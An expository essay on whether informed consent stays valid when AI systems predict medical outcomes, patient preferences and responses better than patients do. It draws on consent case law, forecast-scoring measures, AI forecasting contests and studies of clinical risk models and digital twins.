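# Informed consent when a system predicts the consequences better than the people affected

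## What informed consent does, and what a better predictor changes

Informed consent is a person's agreement to something others propose to do to her, and it counts only if she gives it freely and knows what she is agreeing to. Surgeons need it before operating, researchers before enrolling anyone in a trial, and companies often need some form of it before using personal data. It assumes that she can learn enough about the consequences to decide for herself. Software now forecasts some of those consequences more accurately than she can, and it may also forecast how she will react to what her doctor tells her. It is unsettled in both ethics and law how much her agreement is then worth.

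Consent changes what other people may do. If a patient agrees to surgery, the surgeon's cut is treatment rather than a serious assault. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) said this power looks magical because a mere decision removes a barrier to someone else's action. In a later book review, *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, she gave the examples of consent turning trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games. The consent-giver is the person who can grant the permission, and the consent-seeker is the person or organisation that needs it. Consent is valid when it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the consent-giver.

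The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry also notes that people consent to an act only under a certain description. For example, a man who lets a physician touch his testicles to check for cancer has agreed only to a cancer check. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), a surgeon who performs a different operation from the one the patient agreed to commits battery, but one who performs the right operation without mentioning a risk may be liable for negligence. By that reasoning, a surgeon who doesn't disclose a computer's forecast has obtained consent carelessly, which is a lesser fault than operating without consent.

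Philosophers disagree about when consent creates a permission. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) contrasts two views. On the mental-state view, the permission exists as soon as the person consenting forms the right state of mind, and telling the other party only reports it. On the behavioural view, she has to express her consent. Medicine tends to rely on behaviour, such as signing a form or holding out an arm for a needle. On either view, a system's prediction that she would agree if asked is not yet her agreement.

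### The four elements

Valid consent requires disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity. All four appear in the first article of *The Nuremberg Code*, the rules for human experiments that American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors.

Disclosure is what the person seeking consent tells the person giving it, and the disclosure requirement sets how much she must be told for her consent to be valid. In medicine that usually means the nature of the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The judges in *Cobbs* said that a patient does not need a "mini-course in medical science", but that the doctor must disclose any risk important enough to her decision to count as material. They took this test from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a Washington, D.C., case from the same year, and British law moved to a similar one in *Montgomery* in 2015.

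Understanding is what a person actually grasps, which can be more or less than what was disclosed to her. A consent form that lists every serious risk may be too long for anyone to take in, while a patient who specialises in the disease understands it before her doctor explains anything. People who join drug trials often don't realise that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit them. The understanding requirement specifies what a person must grasp for her consent to be valid. How strict it should be is disputed, and some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

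Consent is voluntary when it is free from coercion, deception and manipulation. Threats clearly make it involuntary, but other kinds of influence are harder to judge. *The Belmont Report* (1979), the founding document of American research ethics, concedes that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a bad prognosis so that the whole sounds better. The doctor hasn't lied or left anything out, but whether he has undermined the patient's consent is an open question.

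Capacity is the ability to understand the information and use it to reach a decision. When a patient lacks it, a relative or other proxy decides for her, or doctors follow instructions she left earlier. Capacity is a threshold, and meeting it doesn't guarantee good decisions. If a Jehovah's Witness with capacity refuses a blood transfusion, his doctors must accept the refusal, even though he may die as a result.

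### From secrecy to consent

For most of its history, Western medicine favoured keeping information from patients. *Decorum*, one of the Hippocratic writings, told physicians to "conceal most things from the patient", and in 1871 Oliver Wendell Holmes was still giving much the same advice to a graduating class of doctors, as *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics* recounts. But the Hippocratic *Prognostics*, quoted in Colgan's *Hippocrates*, recommended foretelling the patient's future in front of him, because a physician who forecasts well wins his trust. The Nuremberg judges made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" for experiments. For treatment, the physician and legal scholar Jay Katz, in *Informed Consent*, dates the American doctrine to a California appeal of 1957, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees*. Martin Salgo had woken with his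 legs paralysed after doctors injected a contrast medium into his aorta for an X-ray, and the doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The judges reversed the award he had won, mainly because of faulty jury instructions on negligence, but their rules for a retrial included "the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". Lytvynenko (2021) shows that French courts were using the phrase "free and informed consent" before *Salgo*. The requirement has since spread beyond medicine to personal data, where, as *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes it, consent is supposed to let people set boundaries around their information much as they do around their bodies and property.

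The doctrine of informed consent never expected doctor and patient to know the same amount. The judges in *Cobbs* derived the duty to disclose from the premise that their knowledge is "not in parity". *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, likewise notes that the doctrine developed in research and medicine, where ordinary people cannot be expected to follow without an explanation. Under *Cobbs*, the doctor explains the risks and the chances of success. The patient then weighs them against her own fears and hopes, which the court said "is not an expert skill".

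*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that the gap between an AI system and its user mirrors the one between expert and layperson, except that the system can improve much faster than a human expert. A better predictor is a system whose forecasts on the matter at hand are more accurate than those of the people affected. If it forecast only the results of treatment, it would pose few problems that surgeons had not posed already, because the patient would hear the forecast and weigh it herself. But some systems also forecast her part of the decision, namely what she wants and what she will do when she hears the forecast.

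### Three kinds of prediction

Suppose a surgeon offers a patient an operation that leads to complications in 2% of cases. A system that analyses her records and scans puts her own risk at 9%. Both figures can be correct. If one patient in twenty has a 9% risk and the other nineteen average about 1.6%, the overall rate is about 2%. Her own outcome will not show whether the system was right, because a 9% risk is compatible with her having a complication or not having one. Only the records of many patients with similar scores could show whether she should trust the system's estimate.

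The 9% is an outcome prediction, a forecast of what will happen if she takes an option. Hospitals are already building tools that make such predictions. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* (2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, describes surgeons moving from a general sense of "high" or "low" risk to a precise, documented score for the individual. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) reports models developed on data from 35,702 adults at three hospitals. Some versions also used measurements taken during and just after the operation. These may help ward staff, but a patient deciding whether to have surgery needs a forecast based only on information available beforehand.

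Outcome prediction makes both disclosure and understanding more difficult. The surgeon could once simply quote the average. Now he has a predicted figure more than four times as high, which the patient would presumably want to hear. She may also want to know where it came from. *Development of a machine learning-derived model to predict unplanned ICU admissions* (2025) calls for hospitals to tell surgical patients that an algorithm may influence their care, and to explain its benefits and limits. Understanding is the harder of the two, because the patient can grasp what nine in a hundred means without grasping why the figure is nine, and her surgeon may be no more able than she is to explain it.

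Preference prediction is a forecast of what a person would choose, or would later be glad to have chosen. The two can differ, as when a system predicts that our patient will refuse the operation but would be glad afterwards to have had it. So far, the main proposals for preference prediction tools concern people who can no longer speak for themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that relatives often guess wrong when they try to decide as the patient would have. One suggested remedy is to fine-tune a language model on the patient's digital footprint and have it simulate her choices. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that people can directly read any real evidence of her wishes in the footprint, and that without such evidence the model relies on what similar people want.

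Better prediction challenges the element of capacity, and with it the right to decide that capacity confers. A prediction can stand in for the answer an unconscious patient can't give, but our patient is awake and has her own answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already includes the case of patients who refuse treatment that reliable algorithms predict they "will be glad to have undergone". Such a patient doesn't lack capacity just because she is bad at predicting her later feelings. The threshold is whether she can understand and reason about the choice, and most people who meet it are sometimes wrong about their future selves. Still, an accurate forecast that she will be glad gives the hospital a new reason to discount her refusal. The strength of that reason depends on why her consent is needed in the first place, whether to protect her welfare, to respect her autonomy or for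 something else.

Response prediction means forecasting how a person will react to a given message, option or order of options. Doctors have always made rough predictions of this kind. The judges in *Salgo* allowed physicians some discretion over what to say about remote risks because an apprehensive patient might refuse safe surgery. But in the same passage they forbade physicians to play down known risks to win consent.

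Computers can now make some of these forecasts systematically. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), language models given profiles of the human participants reproduced the pattern of results in three psychology experiments. One tested prospect theory (the finding that people treat losses and gains differently), and both the models and the humans showed the effect. Another tested whether people think less of an offer because of who makes it. Neither the humans nor the models with profiles showed that effect, but models without profiles did. These results are for groups and don't show that a model can predict how one frightened patient will react. The evidence on tailored messages is also mixed. Studies summarised in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) often find personalised messages more persuasive, but one found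 that a single targeted message worked no better than a general one.

Even a moderately good prediction of how a patient will respond makes it harder for her consent to be voluntary. Suppose the system predicts that our patient will refuse if the surgeon opens with her 9% risk of complications, and accept if he opens with the 91% chance of avoiding them. Both openings are true, he can follow either with the same full list of facts, and she may understand them equally well. Yet if the forecast is right, the surgeon largely chooses her answer when he chooses the opening. He has to begin somewhere, so he can't avoid this choice, but he can control his reason for making it.

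### Recommendation and steering

A route planner shows why that reason matters. A driver enters her destination and the planner suggests the motorway, but she prefers the coast road and takes it. The planner then works out a new route to the destination she chose, perhaps with a warning that she will arrive twenty minutes later. Its suggestion is a recommendation, meaning advice that names an option and leaves the person to judge it.

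Steering, or navigation, means choosing what a person sees by its predicted effect on what she will do, in order to bring her to a set destination. For example, the operator of a route planner might decide in advance where a driver will end up. The planner shows her the roads she is likely to take towards that place and leaves others off the map. If she turns off anyway, it uses the departure to improve its forecast of her, and changes the display until she is heading towards the destination again. She does all the driving and no one forces her to take a particular road. The destination may even be good for her.

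A surgeon is making a recommendation, and a fairly strong one, if he tells the patient about the 9%, says he would still have the operation in her place, and accepts her refusal. Steering starts when the hospital has already decided on the operation and the system chooses each message to get her to agree. It might first send her a story about a patient who recovered well, then, if she hesitates, arrange a call from a nurse she likes, and then remind her that the waiting list is long. Every message could be accurate, and any one of them could come up in an honest consultation.

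The judges in *Cobbs* said it is up to the patient to determine "the direction in which he believes his interests lie", and that he needs the facts so that he can "chart his course knowledgeably". But a patient whom a system is steering may have all the facts and still not be choosing her own course. She will struggle to tell from a single message whether the system is steering her, and she learns more by saying no and seeing how it responds.

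## What systems predict better than people, and what they do not

So far, we have assumed that the system's estimate is better than any the surgeon's patient could make herself. Whether real systems are that good depends on what they forecast and on what counts as a good forecast, since a single operation cannot show whether the 9% estimate was right or wrong.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters judge many predictions together, on calibration and discrimination. A forecast is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that about nine in a hundred patients given a 9% risk have the complication. It discriminates well if it gave higher risks to the patients who go on to have the complication than to those who don't. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the complication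 was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, depends on both qualities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of people, pᵢ is the probability forecast for person i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened to her and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and being certain and right every time scores 0. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) divides the score into calibration and "resolution", which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

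Suppose 1,000 patients have the operation and 20 will have the complication. One forecast gives every patient the average risk, 2%. The system gives 100 patients a risk of 9% and the other 900 a risk of about 1.2%. Nine of the 100 and eleven of the 900 have the complication, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A third forecast picks out the same 100 patients but puts their risk at 18%.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
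|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for everybody | Yes | 0.50 | 0.0196 |
| 9% for 100 patients, 1.2% for 900 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.0191 |
| 18% for the same 100, 1.2% for 900 | No | 0.68 | 0.0199 |

The system's Brier score is less than 3% better than the flat average's. But the score averages over everyone, and most of the 900 would make the same decision whether they were told 1.2% or 2%. For the 100, the difference between the two predictions may change the decision. One of them who would accept a risk of up to 5% would agree to the operation if told the average and refuse if told the system's figure.

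The same numbers show that the system is poor at predicting which individual patients will have the complication. Of the 100 high-risk patients, 91 do not have it, and more than half of all complications occur in the low-risk group.

The third forecast ranks patients as well as the system does, so it has the same AUC. But it scores worse than a forecast that gives everyone the average risk, and its estimates for 100 people are twice their actual risk. A hospital that knows only a model's AUC therefore can't tell a patient whether to believe her predicted risk.

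### Machines against human forecasters

Forecasting contests offer the most direct comparison, because people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and concluded that the leading models might equal the site's average user. As of mid-2025, top forecasters still beat them.

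A year later the gap had almost closed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) withdrew its author's earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI. AI systems took first and second place in September, and *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) noted that no AI had won the Cup before. Such systems are usually ordinary frontier models inside a "scaffold", which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process.

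One season's winner may have been partly lucky, so comparing teams is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so two equally good teams would usually differ by at least as much through chance alone. This doesn't prove that the teams were equal. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points per question. So far, only the best systems predict about as well as experts, and a hospital or an insurer may well be using a weaker one.

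The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

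Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its two objections are reasonable. Many of the questions meant to test judgement could be answered from sports databases or climate records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The systems may also be copying prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. On some questions they can see the market price, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none, including the superforecasters' median, demonstrably beat it. The finding therefore doesn't show that people forecast better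 than the systems, but it makes a good score on these questions weak evidence that a system can predict what will happen to a patient, because there is no prediction market for her complications.

Results outside the contests vary with the subject. In Roberts (2026), *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, the start-up's earnings forecasts beat those of Wall Street analysts 40 times out of 50. Company earnings are well suited to machine prediction because the records are long and public, and companies report new results every three months. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' accuracy differed greatly between domains, and that giving them recent news helped in some and hurt in others. Among other errors, the models put too much weight on rumours and the most recent events. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may well handle news better.

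Most forecasting contest questions are about whether something will happen. A patient deciding about surgery needs to know what will happen if she has it and if she doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

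Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the records because hospitals had sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Sending an asthmatic patient home because of the low figure would have put that patient in danger. Similarly, surgeons tend to operate on people they judge fit enough, so past outcomes don't directly show how an operation would affect someone they would normally have turned away.

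Researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can make causal forecasts. They can return to a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which is impossible with a patient. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a randomised trial, which usually gives an average effect across its participants.

### Weather and disease

Hurricane models and official forecasters both predict a storm better than a family deciding whether to leave the coast can. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to early September 2026.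 The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. Meteorologists also learn within days how accurate each forecast was, and publishing a forecast doesn't change the storm's course.

Predictions about disease take longer to check. The most ambitious recent model is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It works much like a language model, but it takes a person's diagnoses in order, with their age at each, and estimates which will come next and when. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, then tested it without adjustment on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark. It covers more than 1,000 diseases and did about as well on many of them as models built for a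 single disease. Its average AUC was roughly 0.76 in the British data and 0.67 in the Danish data.

An AUC of 0.67 is close to that of the system in the worked example, so many people whom Delphi-2M ranks as high-risk will stay well and many it ranks as low-risk will fall ill. Its accuracy also fell the further ahead it predicted, to an average AUC of about 0.70 at ten years. A routine blood test of long-term sugar levels predicted diabetes better than the model did. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the British public, so their absolute risks are a poor guide to other people's, even where the model still ranks people correctly by risk.

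Still, for consent, the relevant comparison is between the model and the patient. She has never had most of these diseases, and she can't look up what happened to 400,000 people with histories like hers. A model with only moderate discrimination may easily predict her chance of a heart attack in the next ten years better than she can.

### What she would want

Relatives and other proxies often misjudge what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that asked patients about hypothetical medical situations and asked their proxies to guess the answers. Across nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and having discussed the subject beforehand didn't help either.

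The same three researchers then tried a very crude substitute. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise would not. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) reports that on one set of data this rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. The rule uses nothing about the patient except the prognosis. Like the forecast of 2% for everybody, it works because most people are near the average, and it is bound to be wrong about patients with unusual wishes. A daughter may be the only one who knows that her mother is such a patient, although these figures suggest that daughters also often imagine differences that aren't there.

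A language model trained on the patient's own writing might in principle combine the two kinds of knowledge. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed such a model in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* and argued that it was technically feasible. They didn't build it, so their paper gives no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' 68%.

Experiments with "digital twins", language models set up to answer as particular people would, give a rough idea of how well a system can predict people's preferences. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model given each person's transcript then answered questions from a long-running national survey as that person, and matched their actual answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey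 two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The researchers divide the first figure by the second and report that the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Because the participants were inconsistent, some of the model's apparent errors come from people changing their minds or ticking boxes carelessly.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reports less encouraging results. It covers 19 studies run on American participants and on twins built from those participants' answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins were about 75% accurate, but models given only a person's demographic details were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because a typical answer is rarely far wrong about anyone but reveals hardly anything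 about how one person differs from the next. The detailed personal information did improve the correlation. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a hospital that relied on them would predict some patients' answers less accurately than others'.

Commercial claims go well beyond this. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) describes Thorsten-4, a model made by millionways. The company says the model uses transcripts, emails and calls to predict how people think, decide and act, and advertises an accuracy of 90%. There is some scientific basis for inferring people's psychology from their language, but the site also cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which counts of different categories of words explained only about 5% of the variation. An accuracy of 90% means little unless we know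 how often the most common answer is correct. If nine patients in ten accept an operation, a program that always predicts "yes" is 90% accurate even though it identifies none of the refusals.

Forecasting whether a patient will later be glad is a separate problem, and people are often bad at it. Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, repeatedly asked kidney patients on dialysis about their mood over a week. The patients were about as happy as healthy people of similar age and background, while healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. In this case, a forecaster using only other patients' reports could predict better than the person about to start treatment. But such reports come from people who accepted the treatment. Someone who refuses an operation never finds out how she would have felt after it, so nobody can check the forecast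 that she, in particular, would have been glad.

### Single lives

The Fragile Families Challenge showed how hard it can be to predict individual lives, even with detailed data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes how 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. The teams used nearly 13,000 variables on thousands of families, which a long-running American study had collected from the children's birth to age nine. Even the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that sociologists had picked in advance.

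Two obvious explanations are that machine learning was too weak in 2017, when the teams did their work, and that a few thousand families were too few. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model like those behind chatbots on Danish national registers, which record millions of residents' jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses. The model was better than the existing methods they compared it with at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, so more data and newer methods do help. However, early death is easier to predict than a teenager's grades because age, sex and illness are already fairly good predictors of it, and the model still made many mistakes about individuals.

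*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2024) reports long interviews with 40 of the families from the original study. It concludes that some of the error came from things that a bigger dataset or a better algorithm might have caught, and the rest from events that happened after the data ended or that no survey would have recorded. No forecaster working from the same information, however intelligent, could eliminate this second kind of error. Nobody knows how large it is. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that predictability in social systems has a ceiling, but says we don't yet know where it is.

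Predictions are less reliable when an outcome depends on a long chain of causes. Suppose a patient wants to know whether an operation will let her go back to work, keep her house and stay near her grandchildren. If that takes five steps, and each has an 80% chance of going well once the previous one has, the chance that all five go well is only about 33%. Small errors at each step also compound. If the true chance at each step is 70%, the overall chance is about 17%, half of what she was told. Her surgeon's system may also predict the first step very well but have no data on the fourth.

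Rare events cause a different difficulty. A system might correctly flag 90% of the patients who will have a complication and wrongly flag 10% of those who won't. If the complication strikes one patient in 1,000, then among 10,000 patients the system flags nine of the ten real cases along with 999 false alarms, so a flagged patient's risk is still below 1%. Checking the calibration of such forecasts takes an enormous number of patients, and events without precedent have no past cases to count. Alexander's example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* is AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and machine, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts among their underestimates. One miss doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but he says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in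 the same direction show poor calibration.

Finally, a predicted risk is an average for a group, though it is easy to read as a fact about one person. Our patient's 9% is the average for people who resemble her in the respects the system measures. Another model, with one more blood test, might split the same 100 patients into 50 with a risk of 15% and 50 with a risk of 3%. Both models would be calibrated, yet her figure would change from 9% to either 15% or 3% without any change in her body.

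Real models that perform equally well overall can disagree widely about the same patient. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients*, Li and colleagues (2020) used 19 methods to predict heart disease and stroke from the records of 3.6 million English patients. The methods discriminated about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not have noticed that they disagreed about individual patients or that some underestimated risk. Patients whose risk was around 10% according to QRISK3, the standard British calculator, got anything from 2.9% to 9.2% from one alternative and from 2.4% to 7.2% from another. Of the patients whom QRISK3 put above a treatment threshold of 7.5%, more than half would have fallen below it under a different method. Part of the disagreement was due to error, because the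 methods that underestimated risk had mishandled patients who left the records early.

### Where the premise holds now

The premise holds whenever a system predicts better than the people affected, which is much easier than predicting better than a professional. It holds for hurricanes and other weather a few days ahead, for company earnings, and for many public events of the kind used in forecasting contests. AI that matches superforecasters on such questions is much more accurate than almost everyone affected by the outcomes.

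Systems also predict many medical risks better than people do, provided that the hospital has checked the model's calibration on patients like its own and the question is how often something happens to such patients. The claim is much weaker when a patient asks what each choice would do to her, as patients usually do. It is false for most of the larger consequences she may care about, such as her marriage or her career in ten years, because a forecast of these can sound exact but be hardly better than the average for people of her background.

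How well a system compares with people at predicting a patient's preferences depends largely on whether she can speak. When she is unconscious, a relative predicts them correctly about two-thirds of the time, and even a simple rule can match that. A patient who is awake can tell the surgeon what she wants, and none of the digital twins is nearly as accurate as asking her. The best forecast of her operation's outcome may also need her help, because she may know things that are missing from her records, such as that she stopped taking her blood thinners a month ago or that nobody will be at home to look after her when she leaves hospital.

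## Must the person understand what the system understands?

Suppose neither our patient nor her surgeon knows why the system puts her risk at 9%. Whether this invalidates her consent depends on how much a person has to understand before her agreement counts, and philosophers were arguing about that long before hospitals had predictive software.

### The standard view

The usual answer is that a patient must understand the same facts the surgeon must disclose, and that her consent is invalid if the surgeon fails to disclose them or she fails to understand them. Millum and Bromwich (2021) call this the standard view in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of it, on which consent is typically sufficiently informed when a patient with capacity "understands fully all that has been disclosed" and agrees on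 that basis.

The official codes of research ethics take the same position. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26 things researchers must tell participants, and makes researchers responsible for ensuring that participants have "adequately understood" them. Millum and Bromwich suggest that a fair reading requires a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are. It can't require perfect understanding, since nobody could state the exact probability of every possible harm.

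Many participants in clinical trials lack even a basic understanding of the trial they have joined. Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed American cancer patients within two weeks of the consent process for a trial. Of these, 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% weren't sure. The survey also found that 64% didn't recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

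These patients were not unusual. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk, and only 52% understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. The figures had not improved in 30 years. Forgetting may explain part of the problem, because some of the studies tested people months or years after they had agreed, but Joffe's patients had little time to forget.

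Patients are also poor judges of how much they have understood, so a "yes" to a surgeon's question "Do you understand?" is little evidence that they do. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge. In one, from Argentina, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on the test. Most patients in *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* reported that they understood well, yet one in five could not name their own cancer correctly.

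Understanding varies with the setting. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that only 26% of participants in an Ethiopian malnutrition survey knew it was research. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), Romanian participants averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a test about a standard consent scenario, which is probably easier to follow than a real decision about one's own treatment. Electronic consent forms sometimes improve understanding, according to *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*.

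None of this refutes the standard view. Perhaps much medical research does go ahead without valid consent. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska come close to that conclusion when they call present practice "ethically questionable". But hardly anyone acts as if they believed it. Most people think experimenting on competent adults without their consent is a grave wrong, so if they believed this was happening, one would expect an outcry and a halt to the trials.

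Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand for their consent to be valid, using the low-risk case of giving samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. The panel agreed on a set of facts. The researchers then showed the panel that a third of potential participants had missed some of them, even after a second explanation and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who had missed them.

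### A risk withheld and a risk nobody knows

Millum and Bromwich think the panel's instinct was sound. Their main argument uses two cases first set out in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013). A researcher asks a man to join a trial of a drug that has four risks: A, B, C and D.

Suppose a researcher testing a new drug knows about risks A and B. Nobody knows about risks C and D, so she hasn't been careless. She tells a participant about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands all this and agrees. His consent seems valid, and if it weren't, nobody could test a new drug.

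Now suppose she also knows about C but doesn't tell him. As before, she tells him about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands what she says and agrees, but this time his consent seems invalid.

In both cases he has the same capacity, nobody threatens him, and he understands the same facts about the drug but doesn't know about D. So neither his understanding nor his ignorance can explain why his consent is valid in only one of them. The only difference is that the researcher now knows about D and isn't telling him. A failure of disclosure can therefore invalidate a person's consent even if he understands as much as someone whose consent is valid, and a person can validly accept a serious risk that he has never heard of.

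A defender of the standard view could reply that the man must understand whatever the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. This gives the right answer in both cases but leaves the view without a rationale. Understanding was supposed to matter because it lets people protect their interests, or decide according to what they care about. There is no reason the facts he needs to do either should be the ones she happens to know.

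Alternatively, the defender could require him to understand every relevant fact that someone could have told him. Then, if an acquaintance of his had just read an unpublished study that reveals risk C, his consent to an honest researcher would be invalid because the acquaintance hadn't told him about it. Millum and Bromwich find this implausible, and predictive software would make the requirement even less plausible. A patient's consent at one hospital would be invalid whenever a better model at another hospital could have produced a different figure.

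A more promising defence is that the man may not understand the same amount in both cases. *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* keeps the core of the standard view but distinguishes being wrong about something from suspending judgement about it. The man with the honest researcher knows that there may be dangers neither of them has heard of. The man with the secretive researcher presumably believes, wrongly, that she has told him every serious risk she knows about, and this false belief could be what spoils his consent. Similarly, 29% of Joffe's patients were mistaken about the trial treatment and 40% were unsure, and being unsure seems much less worrying. In practice, the two explanations will usually agree, because withholding a risk is the obvious way to create the false belief.

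### What the surgeon must say and the patient must grasp

Millum and Bromwich argue that withholding information is a way of controlling someone else's decision. They call this fraudulent disclosure, even when nobody intends to cheat. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance. The researchers thought it didn't matter that the cells were cancerous, and they didn't want to alarm people who were already ill. On this account, the consent was invalid despite their good intentions.

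What a researcher must disclose follows from how this sort of control works. She can exercise it only through information that she has and that bears on the participant's decision. Her silence misleads him only if he would expect her to speak. So she must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. If any of these conditions is missing, his consent can be valid without the disclosure. She must also put the fact in terms he can understand, because explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish amounts to not disclosing them.

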